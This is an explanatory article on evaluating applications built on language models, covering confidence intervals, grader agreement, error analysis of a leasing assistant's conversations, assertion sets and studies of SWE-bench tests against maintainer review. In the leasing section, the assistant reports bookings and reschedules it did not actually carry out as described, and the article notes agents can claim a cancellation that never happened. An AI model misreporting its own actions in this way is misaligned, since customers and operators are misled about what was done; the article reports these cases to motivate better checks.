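# Statistical evaluation of applications built on large language models

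## How applications built on language models are evaluated

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a response to the text it receives. Companies use these models to build products such as customer-service agents, tools that draft clinical notes, and assistants that turn questions into database queries. Evaluating such a product means measuring how well it does its job. This is harder than testing ordinary software because the same request can produce different responses and many requests have more than one good answer.

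### Benchmarks and product evaluation

"Evaluation" can refer to benchmarking a model or to testing a product built on one. A benchmark tests general-purpose models on a fixed set of tasks, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, so that researchers and buyers can compare them. A product evaluation measures the whole system, including its prompts, retrieved documents, tools and user interface, in the setting where people use it. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* and found that some teams consult benchmarks when they choose a model, but that nobody ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate a live product.

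*AI Evals*, a guide on hamel.dev, gives the example of an online shop whose agent cancels orders. The agent must pick the correct order, call the shop's cancellation tool, and wait for the tool to succeed before telling the customer that the order is cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond gives the shop very little information about whether the agent will do this correctly, since the benchmark has no access to the shop's systems.

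### Ways to grade an output

Product evaluation starts from the trace, the complete record of one session's user messages, tool calls, retrieved documents and responses. A grader then evaluates the trace. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, people and models.

An assertion is a rule written in code that returns pass or fail. For the cancellation agent, a programmer could write one that checks the shop's database after the session to confirm that the right order, and no other, now has the status "cancelled". It checks the database because an agent can write "your order is cancelled" without having cancelled anything. Assertions are fast and cheap, and they return the same result every time for the same input. However, they reject good outputs that take a form the programmer did not foresee.

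A person can judge qualities that no rule captures, such as whether an explanation of a refund would make sense to an annoyed customer. A qualified person's verdict is called a human label, and it serves as the reference for the other graders. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade the application's output, for instance with a pass or a fail on one question. It can grade free-form text, and a team can run it on far more traces than people could read. However, its verdict may change from one run to the next, and the team needs to compare its verdicts with human labels before relying on them. Teams decide which failures are worth a grader by reading traces and counting what goes wrong.

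All of these methods grade outputs, whereas an online experiment, or A/B test, measures what happens to users. The shop randomly assigns customers to the old or new version of the agent and compares, say, how many contact support again within a week. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups. According to Anthropic, the drawbacks are that a test needs enough traffic, takes days or weeks, covers only changes the team has deployed, and gives little indication of why a metric changed.

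### A score as an estimate

If the shop grades 100 sessions and 90 pass, the 90% pass rate describes only those 100 sessions. The shop wants to know the pass rate over all sessions, including next month's. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population that nobody sees in full. The score is then an estimate of the population's average, and another draw of 100 would have given a somewhat different score.

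The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary from draw to draw. For a proportion p from n independent items it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.90 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.09 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within that distance of its centre. Here that is 5.9 points, so the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%. If the shop drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many sessions.

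The formula is an approximation that works poorly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true pass rates and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When every item passes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width, even with only 20 items. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that avoids this problem. For 90 passes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, close to the simple formula's result. For 20 passes in 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%.

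A confidence interval is unreliable if the sample is not random, with some sessions more likely to be included for reasons related to their quality. If a team reads only the sessions customers complained about, its sample won't represent the rest, and Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse and skews toward severe problems. The items must also be independent. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times larger once he accounted for the grouping. Similarly, twenty sessions with one customer provide less information than twenty sessions with twenty customers.

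These calculations are simple, but researchers often skip them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. *evalci* (2026) reports a re-analysis of one public comparison of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

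### Errors made by the grader

So far we have assumed that every pass or fail verdict is correct. To check a model judge, a team runs it on outputs that humans have already labeled and counts where its verdicts differ from theirs. The counts below come from an example on hamel.dev.

| | Judge flags a failure | Judge passes the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds a failure | 8 | 2 | 10 |
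| Person finds none | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 13 | 97 | 110 |

The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. ("Positive" means that a failure is present, as in a medical test.) The true negative rate is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Both rates are estimates too, and with only ten failures, the Wilson interval for the true positive rate runs from 49% to 94%.

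The judge and the person agree on 103 of the 110 outputs, or 93.6%. That sounds impressive until one notices that a judge which passed everything would agree on 100 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its 13 flags at random. Both raters would flag the same output with probability 10/110 × 13/110 and pass it with probability 100/110 × 97/110, for a total of 0.812. Kappa is therefore (0.936 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812), or about 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

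Kappa depends on how common failures are, which makes it awkward as the only measure of a judge. If the judge's two rates stay the same but there are 1,000 good outputs for the 10 failures, the judge raises 50 false alarms and kappa drops to 0.22. It also flags 5.7% of outputs when only 1% are failures. A team can correct such a count with a set of human labels, but Arawjo shows that high agreement does not by itself make raw judge scores safe to analyse.

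### How common each method is

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied people who build agents (applications in which a model carries out a task over several steps). They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 valid survey responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. They report that 74% of these systems use human checking, 52% use model judges and 42% use rules.

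The survey question does not support the abstract's description of the first figure as the share of agents that "depend primarily on human evaluation". It asked respondents to tick every method currently in their system that gave them confidence in its output, so a team that checks a few outputs a month counts the same as a team whose experts approve each one. The categories are also broad. Human checking includes deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and the model-based group includes checks in which a model answers several times and the system compares the answers. The question was optional, and only 31 respondents with deployed systems answered it, so the percentages represent about 23, 16 and 13 teams. Even for a random sample of 31, the Wilson interval around 74% would run from 57% to 86%.

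Pan and her colleagues recruited respondents through events and a course at Berkeley, a practitioners' meetup and social networks, so the sample was not random. They acknowledge that it probably skews toward their own professional circles. The teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. All the data date from April to November 2025, and the researchers advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

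LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a larger survey with 1,340 responses from late 2025, found a similar pattern with a smaller gap. The company, which sells evaluation tools, reports that 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model judges, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those who evaluate. Just over half (52.4%) ran tests on a prepared set of examples. In the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, 12 of 19 practitioners began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product and going by feel, and only three used model judges. These studies suggest that people still did much of the checking in 2025, but none measured how well they did it.

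### The case against relying on informal checks

In line with much practical advice, Anthropic claims that teams get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition, but that this stops working once the agent is in production and growing. At that point, it says, users report that the agent feels worse after a change, and the team cannot tell a real decline from noise. Anthropic says it relied on feedback from employees and users when it started building its own coding agent, Claude Code, and added formal tests later. It bases this account on experience and offers no comparison between teams that moved on from informal checks and teams that did not.

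Van der Maden and colleagues, by contrast, regard informal checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems that should be supported rather than replaced. One of their participants called such checks "irreplaceable", but another complained that "humans don't scale". The disagreement is partly about what the checks are for. Someone who tries out a product may notice a failure that nobody had thought to test for, however large the product is. Scale, complexity and stakes should matter when the task is instead to find out how often that failure occurs.

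The standard error depends on the number of sessions in the sample and hardly at all on the number in the population, so 100 random sessions describe a million about as precisely as they describe ten thousand. But a sample of 100 will miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions about nine times in ten, even though that failure will occur about a thousand times in a million sessions. Improvements also tend to shrink as a product matures, and smaller ones take more sessions to detect. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks because early changes have large effects. If a change raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, about 15 sessions per version are enough for the difference to exceed its 95% margin of error. A rise from 90% to 92% requires nearly 1,600 by the same rough calculation.

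More complex applications tend to fail more often and are harder to grade. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds only 82% of the time. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that errors grew with the complexity of the task, especially when a system combined different kinds of data. Longer traces take longer to read, so graders can review fewer of them in the same time. When many answers are acceptable, rules reject good outputs and qualified people disagree about the label. The team may also be unsure whether a low score is due to the prompt, the retrieval or the model.

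The amount and kind of error a team can accept depend on the stakes. An interval from 84% to 96% may be good enough for a tool that suggests recipes. One of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed works on clinical documentation, where a single wrong word can invalidate an entire report. Such a team would want a grader with a very high true positive rate and would accept more false alarms to get it. Showing that a grader meets this standard requires many real failures, each labeled by someone with clinical training, whose time is expensive.

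## Reading traces and counting failures in a leasing assistant

A team can build a grader only for a failure it already knows about, and the usual way to learn how a product fails is to read its traces. A well-documented example comes from Nurture Boss, whose assistant deals with tenants and prospective tenants on behalf of apartment managers. People reach it by text message, voice or web chat, and it answers questions, looks up vacant apartments and books tours. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how the founder's team built a simple page that showed each conversation next to a space for notes. The team read dozens of conversations and found several weeks' worth of repairs to make. Husain worked with the company as a consultant and teaches a paid course on evaluation, so he has an interest in the method's success.

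### What the conversations contained

In a recorded lesson, *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain and his co-teacher Shreya Shankar go through some of the company's anonymised traces. In one, a person in California who was planning a move to Texas accepted the assistant's offer of a virtual tour. The assistant called its scheduling tool and said the virtual tour was booked, but the building had no virtual tours and the tool had booked an in-person visit. When the customer pointed out that the date was wrong, the assistant called the same tool again and said it had rescheduled the tour, but the customer now had two bookings.

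Another customer texted to ask for a one-bedroom apartment whose bathroom was not connected to the bedroom. The assistant ignored the bathroom requirement and sent a list of three apartments. When the customer repeated the request, it promised to check but did nothing further. It had also formatted the list in markdown, whose symbols for bold type and links show up as stray asterisks and brackets in a text message. A third customer asked to be told when an apartment with a study became available. The assistant replied that it had no specific information, and Husain noted that it should have passed the conversation to a human.

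A reader can recognise "Your virtual tour is all set" as a failure only by knowing what the building offers. The presenters conclude that someone who knows the product must read the traces. They also pasted the bathroom conversation into ChatGPT, which identified the missed request, though they doubted that it would flag the markdown. This was one informal trial, so it is weak evidence of what current models can catch. The tour example supports their conclusion better, because a model cannot check a reply against a policy it has not been given.

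### Notes, groups and counts

Error analysis turns such observations into a list of failure modes with a count for each. Its steps come from qualitative research, where "open coding" means writing free-form notes on the material and "axial coding" means grouping those notes.

The current guide on hamel.dev recommends starting with about 100 traces that cover different users and tasks. A reviewer reads them and notes whatever went wrong from the user's point of view. *Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) suggests writing each note so that a new employee could understand it. The reviewer describes the problem and leaves the cause for later, which makes it possible to get through more traces. Reviewers also note problems that are not the model's fault. If a support agent says an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer records the missing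 link even if the agent has no way to fetch one. In the lesson, Husain estimates about 30 seconds per trace for someone who already knows the assistant's standing instructions and can skip them.

The reviewer should read at least the first 30 traces without help from an AI agent. According to the guide, early suggestions can bias the reviewer's judgment, and the agent may miss failures that take product knowledge to recognize. The agent can then use the reviewer's notes to look for similar failures in the remaining traces, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The figures of 30 and 100 are rules of thumb from teaching and consulting and are not based on experiments.

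A language model can also propose the groups, but its proposals need editing. In the lesson, Anthropic's model Claude suggested headings such as "temporal contextual awareness", and Shankar objected that nobody else could label traces with a category that vague. The guide also warns that a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although they need unrelated fixes. Husain and Shankar advise keeping to fewer than ten main failure modes. A "none of the above" category helps reveal notes that fit no other category.

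A spreadsheet can then count the notes in each group. In the lesson, 100 traces yielded about 40 errors. One conversation can contain several errors (the bathroom conversation had three notes), so this does not mean that 40% of conversations failed. In the *Field Guide*, Husain reports that three groups accounted for over 60% of all problems: awkward replies or lost context, failures to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. When people wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now", the assistant got the date wrong 66% of the time.

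The team sorted the date failures into types, wrote tests for them and measured the assistant's progress. Its success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. Husain does not describe the repairs or give the sample sizes, but the rise is too large to be due to chance unless the samples were tiny. If the assistant had succeeded in 7 of 21 conversations before the repairs and 20 of 21 after, the Wilson intervals would be 17% to 55% and 77% to 99%. The 95% rate is less certain to hold for new conversations, because the team wrote its tests after studying particular failures, and a repair can work for familiar phrasings but fail for others.

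The guide advises reading traces until new ones neither reveal another failure mode nor change the definition of an existing one. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. The guide also recommends reading more than 100 traces if the reviewer is still learning from them, and repeating the review after any major change to the product.

### What 100 traces can miss

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random traces contain no example of it is

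P(missed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure in 1% of conversations and a sample of 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

| True rate of the failure | Missed by 30 traces | Missed by 100 traces | Missed by 1,000 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |

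A hundred traces are therefore enough to find the failures that trouble users every day, which is what Nurture Boss needed. But they would probably not include a rare but serious failure, such as a discriminatory remark to an applicant, which might occur once in a thousand conversations.

The same formula shows what a team may conclude from a clean sample. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the rate at which a sample with no failures would turn up only 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the solution is roughly

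p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 100 random traces still allows a true rate of about 3%, or 300 conversations a month for an assistant that handles 10,000. (The Wilson interval, which spreads its 5% error over both ends, puts the upper limit at 3.7%.)

Saturation is subject to the same limit. If a reviewer stops after 30 random traces in a row without a new failure mode, up to 9.5% of conversations could still contain a failure that is not on the list. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the reviewer used the results to decide when to stop.

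Counts of the failures that do appear are also rough. If one failure mode appears in 12 of 100 random traces and another in 8, the Wilson intervals are 7% to 20% and 4% to 15%. Both failures are clearly worth attention, but a second sample might easily reverse their order.

These calculations all assume a random sample, but the advice on sampling has changed. In 2025 Husain and Shankar told beginners to start with random traces, whereas the current guide has an agent cluster the traces by content and choose a varied selection. A varied selection is more likely to include unusual requests, but its failure rates don't estimate the rates across all conversations. For example, an agent might sort conversations into ten topics and pick ten from each. If rescheduling makes up 2% of all conversations and half of those go wrong, rescheduling failures make up 1% of all conversations. The sample will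 contain ten rescheduling conversations, about five of them failures, so rescheduling failures will make up about 5% of the sample.

Picking traces because a user complained or a program flagged them distorts the count further. Weighting can correct this if the team knows how likely each trace was to be chosen. The guide on hamel.dev also recommends including some random traces in every batch to find failures that the existing signals miss. Those random traces can also serve as a small sample for estimating failure rates.

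### One expert as the final judge

Husain and Shankar recommend having one person who knows the field, such as a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts, decide whether an awkward reply counts as a failure. They call this person a "benevolent dictator" and argue that a single judge applies one standard throughout, while committees get stuck in disagreements. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one conversation, they think its product's scope is probably too broad. They make an exception for large organisations and for products that serve several fields or cultures, where reviewers should label the same traces independently, measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa and use the disagreements to clarify the definitions.

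But one expert's blind spots then become the standard for the whole product. The interviews by van der Maden and colleagues include a team whose chatbot sounded fine to its makers until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. Another participant watched people use a voice assistant that did something only roughly related to what they had asked. The engineers considered this a bug, but the user was delighted. A single judge's labels would have been consistent in both cases, and no agreement statistic could have exposed the problem, because computing one requires a second rater. Relying on one judge makes sense for a small team that needs to get decisions made, but it's worth having a second person from a different background label some of the same traces.

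### Criteria that change during grading

Even one expert may revise their standards while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks. A model proposes criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks whose results best match those marks.

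Nine practitioners used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on a prompt that told a model to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any output in which an entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided that most of the entities being proper nouns was enough. One of the two also admitted to giving bad grades to outputs they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

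This kind of drift can distort comparisons over time. If a reviewer grades January's traces by the "all" rule and February's by the "most" rule, the pass rate will go up even if the product has not changed. Reviewers can fix this by regrading the earlier traces after the definition changes, as several participants wanted to do.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have settled the criteria. People were adapting their standards to the outputs in front of them, so a new prompt or model could change those standards again. The evidence for this is limited, since participants spent less than an hour on a task that the researchers had mostly chosen. A leasing manager with years of experience would probably start with firmer views about what counts as a botched booking. However, Husain describes an expert at the software company Honeycomb who found, while grading AI-written database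 queries, that he had been judging some edge cases inconsistently.

It's also unclear whether such changes are improvements. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have worked out what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. Recording the reason for each change would help a team tell which happened.

The guide on hamel.dev advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading any traces, mainly because of criteria drift. Reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that are not on it. In the guide's example, a support agent correctly follows the policy of passing refund requests to a human, but only someone who reads a few of the conversations will realise how frustrating the process is for customers.

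### Traces that are too long or too private to read

At 30 seconds per trace, 100 text-message conversations take 50 minutes to read. An agent that works through dozens of steps can leave a trace that takes ten minutes to read, so 100 of them would take almost 17 hours. Reading the 299 traces needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 1% of traces would take about 50 hours.

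To save time, the guide suggests looking for the first error in a long trace, since later ones often follow from it. Review software can hide tool outputs until the reader asks for them, or extract the relevant clauses from a long contract and link to the original pages. For agents, Husain and Shankar recommend counting failures in a table, with a row for each last step that succeeded and a column for each step that failed. If one cell has a high count, for example the one for traces where the agent wrote a database query but failed to run it, the team knows to look there.

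Stopping at the first error undercounts later ones, a problem the guide does not mention. Suppose an assistant's apartment search fails in 20% of conversations and its booking step fails in 10%, independently of each other. A reviewer who records only the first error will log booking failures in 8% of conversations, because the other 2% already had a search error. After the team repairs the search, booking failures will seem to become more common.

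Some teams are not allowed to read their users' conversations. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied product teams at Microsoft, where privacy rules kept developers from seeing commercial customers' data. One participant called this a "huge, huge challenge". Hamel.dev suggests that such teams start with customers who agree to share their traces, then turn to experts who already have permission to see the data, then to redacted traces, and use invented conversations only as a last resort. Invented conversations can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens to real users.

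### From a finding to a change

Many teams skip all of this and judge a product by trying it out. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the practice, arguing that users legitimately disagree about quality and that familiar metrics often miss what matters. Some of the informal checks in their interviews were fairly methodical. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the replies aloud and marked in a large spreadsheet whether each sounded like the character. A researcher on an educational product examined his own likes and dislikes and turned them into written criteria, much as a reviewer turns open notes into failure modes. In both cases, though, the tester made up the inputs, so the results cannot show how often customers run into a problem.

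Van der Maden and colleagues cite the Microsoft study by Nahar and colleagues as evidence of how much teams rely on manual work, but they misreport two of its figures. They write that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the study, 76.6% is the share of respondents who reported spending manual effort, with no indication of how much, and the 36.3% refers to the complaint that teams lack proper evaluation, not to teams that have it. The survey went to 12,878 employees, of whom 332 replied and 182 answered the part about language models. It supports the claim that manual checking was common among those who replied, but it doesn't establish how teams divide their time.

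The most useful finding from the interviews is that 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One participant asked, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" A groundedness score measures how well the retrieved documents support an answer, but it doesn't identify which part of the system needs repair.

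Error analysis narrows this gap when the failures are concrete. "The assistant booked a second tour instead of moving the first" points directly to the scheduling tool. When the cause is less obvious, Husain and Shankar suggest asking the failed question again on its own. If a shopping assistant gives the wrong return policy in the fourth turn and also when asked directly, the fault probably lies in its information. If it answers correctly when asked directly, it is losing track of the conversation. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, since some of their participants had found it easier to start over than to trace a fault.

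A note such as "patronising" is harder to act on, because the tone might come from the wording of the prompt, the length of the replies or the structure of the conversation. Organisations can also ignore clear findings. One participant said that when evaluators reported problems late in development, their colleagues released the product anyway, and nobody went back to fix it.

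## What assertions and code tests catch and miss

Once a team has found a specific failure, such as the leasing assistant booking a second tour instead of moving the first, a programmer can often write an assertion to catch it. The assertion would check the calendar after each rescheduling request and fail the conversation if the customer has two tours. Requirements such as "be concise" or "sound friendly" are harder to put into code, and a long list of checks creates its own problems.

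### Assertions written from prompt edits

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that writes assertions and then discards the bad ones. The program used GPT-4. Newer models would probably write better checks, but the arithmetic of combining checks is the same.

The program starts from the edits developers make to their prompts. In the researchers' example, a developer writes a prompt for a model to explain why a user might enjoy a film. The developer requests a concise note in one version, sets a limit of 100 words in the next, and later forbids any mention of the user's race or ethnicity. Such edits often respond to a failure the developer has seen. Since the model may still not follow the new instruction, each edit suggests something to check. The researchers found similar kinds of edits across 19 applications built by users of LangChain's tools.

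For each edit, GPT-4 lists criteria in plain language and then writes a Python function for each one. Some functions are assertions in the strict sense, such as a word count. Others send a yes-or-no question to a language model, such as whether the response is concise, which makes them small model judges. A few edits can produce more than 50 functions, many of them redundant. In a code review application, the developer had reworded the request for a clear and concise review several times, and five functions checked for the same thing.

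To filter the functions, SPADE needs a sample of outputs that a person has labeled good or bad. It uses two measures:

Coverage = bad outputs that the set fails / all bad outputs

False failure rate = good outputs that the set fails / all good outputs

Coverage is the true positive rate of the whole set of assertions, and the false failure rate is one minus the set's true negative rate. An output passes only if it passes every assertion, because one defect is enough to make it bad. For example, a film note that mentions the user's ethnicity is unacceptable even if it stays under 100 words.

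SPADE then looks for a small set of functions with coverage of at least 60% and a false failure rate of at most 25%. Its preferred method also tries to keep any function that could catch failures the rest of the set would miss, even if it caught nothing in the labeled sample. For example, a length limit looks useless if all the labeled outputs are short. GPT-4 decides which functions make others redundant, and the researchers found 82% of those decisions correct on average.

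### How false failures add up

Adding an assertion to a set can only raise its coverage and its false failure rate, or leave them unchanged. If k assertions each wrongly fail a share f of good outputs, independently of one another, the share of good outputs that fail at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If ten assertions each wrongly fail 2% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of good outputs. Fifty such assertions reject 64%. The total for ten would be 2% if they all failed the same good outputs and 20% if no two failed the same one.

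Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and the ten assertions catch all of them. They also fail about 165 of the 900 good outputs. The team would measure a failure rate of 26% when the true rate is 10%, and 62% of the failures it investigated would be false alarms. False alarms accumulate like this when a team combines the assertions into one pass rate or blocks every output that fails any check. Reporting each assertion separately avoids this.

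Shankar and colleagues saw this happen in an application that suggests outfits. Of its 106 candidate functions, 67 met the 25% limit individually. Together, those 67 failed 97% of the bad outputs, but also 88% of the good ones. If 67 assertions were independent, a false failure rate of 3.1% each would produce that 88%. In four of the nine applications they tested, functions that met the limit individually exceeded it as a set. The table shows the results after SPADE reduced those sets.

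| Application | Functions, before and after | False failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit suggestions | 67 → 40 | 88% → 22% | 97% → 62% |
| Summaries of earnings calls | 37 → 26 | 67% → 21% | 100% → 98% |
| Lecture summaries | 32 → 24 | 53% → 19% | 100% → 100% |
| Negotiation strategies | 20 → 17 | 44% → 19% | 100% → 100% |

In the sample of lecture summaries, the remaining functions caught every bad output that the discarded ones had caught. For outfits, reducing false alarms meant missing more than a third of the bad outputs.

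According to the paper's abstract, SPADE reduces the number of assertions by 14% and false failures by 21%. The detailed results show that these are percentage points. On average across the nine applications, the share of candidate functions kept fell from 56% to 42%, and the false failure rate fell from about 32% to 10%, a drop of two-thirds.

These rates are probably optimistic, because SPADE selected the functions and measured them on the same examples. Each application had only about 75 examples, most of them made with ChatGPT, and about 40 were good outputs. An assertion that wrongly fails 2% of good outputs would have a 45% chance of failing none of those 40. A team could easily approve ten such assertions one by one without noticing that together they reject nearly a fifth of its good outputs.

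### What rules check well and what they miss

Rules work best when code can determine the right answer. A program can check whether a reply is valid JSON, a structured data format, by trying to parse it. It can also inspect tool calls. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to call a tool that verifies the customer's identity and to refund no more than $100.

A database check, like the one for the order-cancellation agent, tests what Anthropic calls the outcome, the state of the environment at the end of a session. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, checks that an order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared. Such a check would have caught the leasing assistant's "virtual" tour, since the scheduling record showed an in-person visit. It also doesn't restrict how the agent words its reply.

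Anthropic recommends grading an agent's result rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that their designers did not expect. But some steps matter regardless of the result. A refund issued without an identity check can leave the same record as a proper one, so the team needs a separate rule for the identity-check tool call.

Rules are much worse at checking meaning. Shankar and colleagues show an assertion for an application that writes welcome emails to new customers. It checks whether the email encourages the customer to get in touch by searching for five phrases, including "reach out" and "if you have any questions". An email that says "please do not reach out to us" would pass, and one that says "write to us any time" would fail unless it also contained a listed phrase. The search is case-sensitive, so it also misses "If you have any questions" at the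 start of a sentence. Yet on the labeled sample, this assertion rejected all the bad emails and none of the good ones.

Omissions are hard to catch with code because each request has its own requirements. A rule could confirm that every apartment the leasing assistant lists exists and is vacant, but it wouldn't detect that the assistant had ignored the customer's request for a bathroom not connected to the bedroom. The programmer could add a rule about bathrooms, but the next customer will want something else. Tone is also hard to check. A list of banned words may catch an insult but won't catch a patronising reply in polite language. SPADE's function for checking professional language uses a language model to judge the response.

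An assertion also needs testing. Hamel.dev recommends trying it on at least one output that should pass and one that should fail for every condition. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' repairs to slow software, found that in most of the repairs projects accepted, the accompanying tests also passed on the unrepaired code, so passing them was no evidence that the repair had worked.

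### Software tests compared with human review

Rule-based checks should work best on software, since a test can run a program and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed, and with tests that check whether existing features still work. An agent reads the problem and changes the code without seeing the tests. In an actual project, the maintainers would receive the change as a pull request and decide whether to merge it.

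METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared such tests with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

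Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original work took. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, as the Wilson interval for zero mergeable changes out of four runs from 0% to 49%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

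METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change, which matters because reviewers may hold AI-written code to a different standard. A survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written revisions without further explanation, even when the automated checks had passed.

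The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68. After this adjustment, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About 56% of attempts had passed, so maintainers would reject roughly 43% of the changes that passed, or about 63% without the adjustment. METR summarizes the result by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed.

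The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human changes. The Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and replacing the 68% with those limits would put the share rejected between 30% and 53%.

Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem, faults the tests were meant to catch. A team adapting this method should count the two kinds of rejection separately, because a failure to solve the problem matters to everyone, while poor style may not matter to a company that needs a script to run once.

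METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers judged old problems without their usual automated tools, though METR favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so the percentages do not describe current agents.

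### Good work that fails the check

Tests can also reject good work. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. By contrast, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention. Other tests checked for fixes that the description had not requested.

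METR counted failed changes that a maintainer would have merged, while OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution. An agent may write incorrect code for a problem with a flawed test, and a maintainer may reject working code for its style. OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for its model. The 82 problems that OpenAI found to be flawed make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

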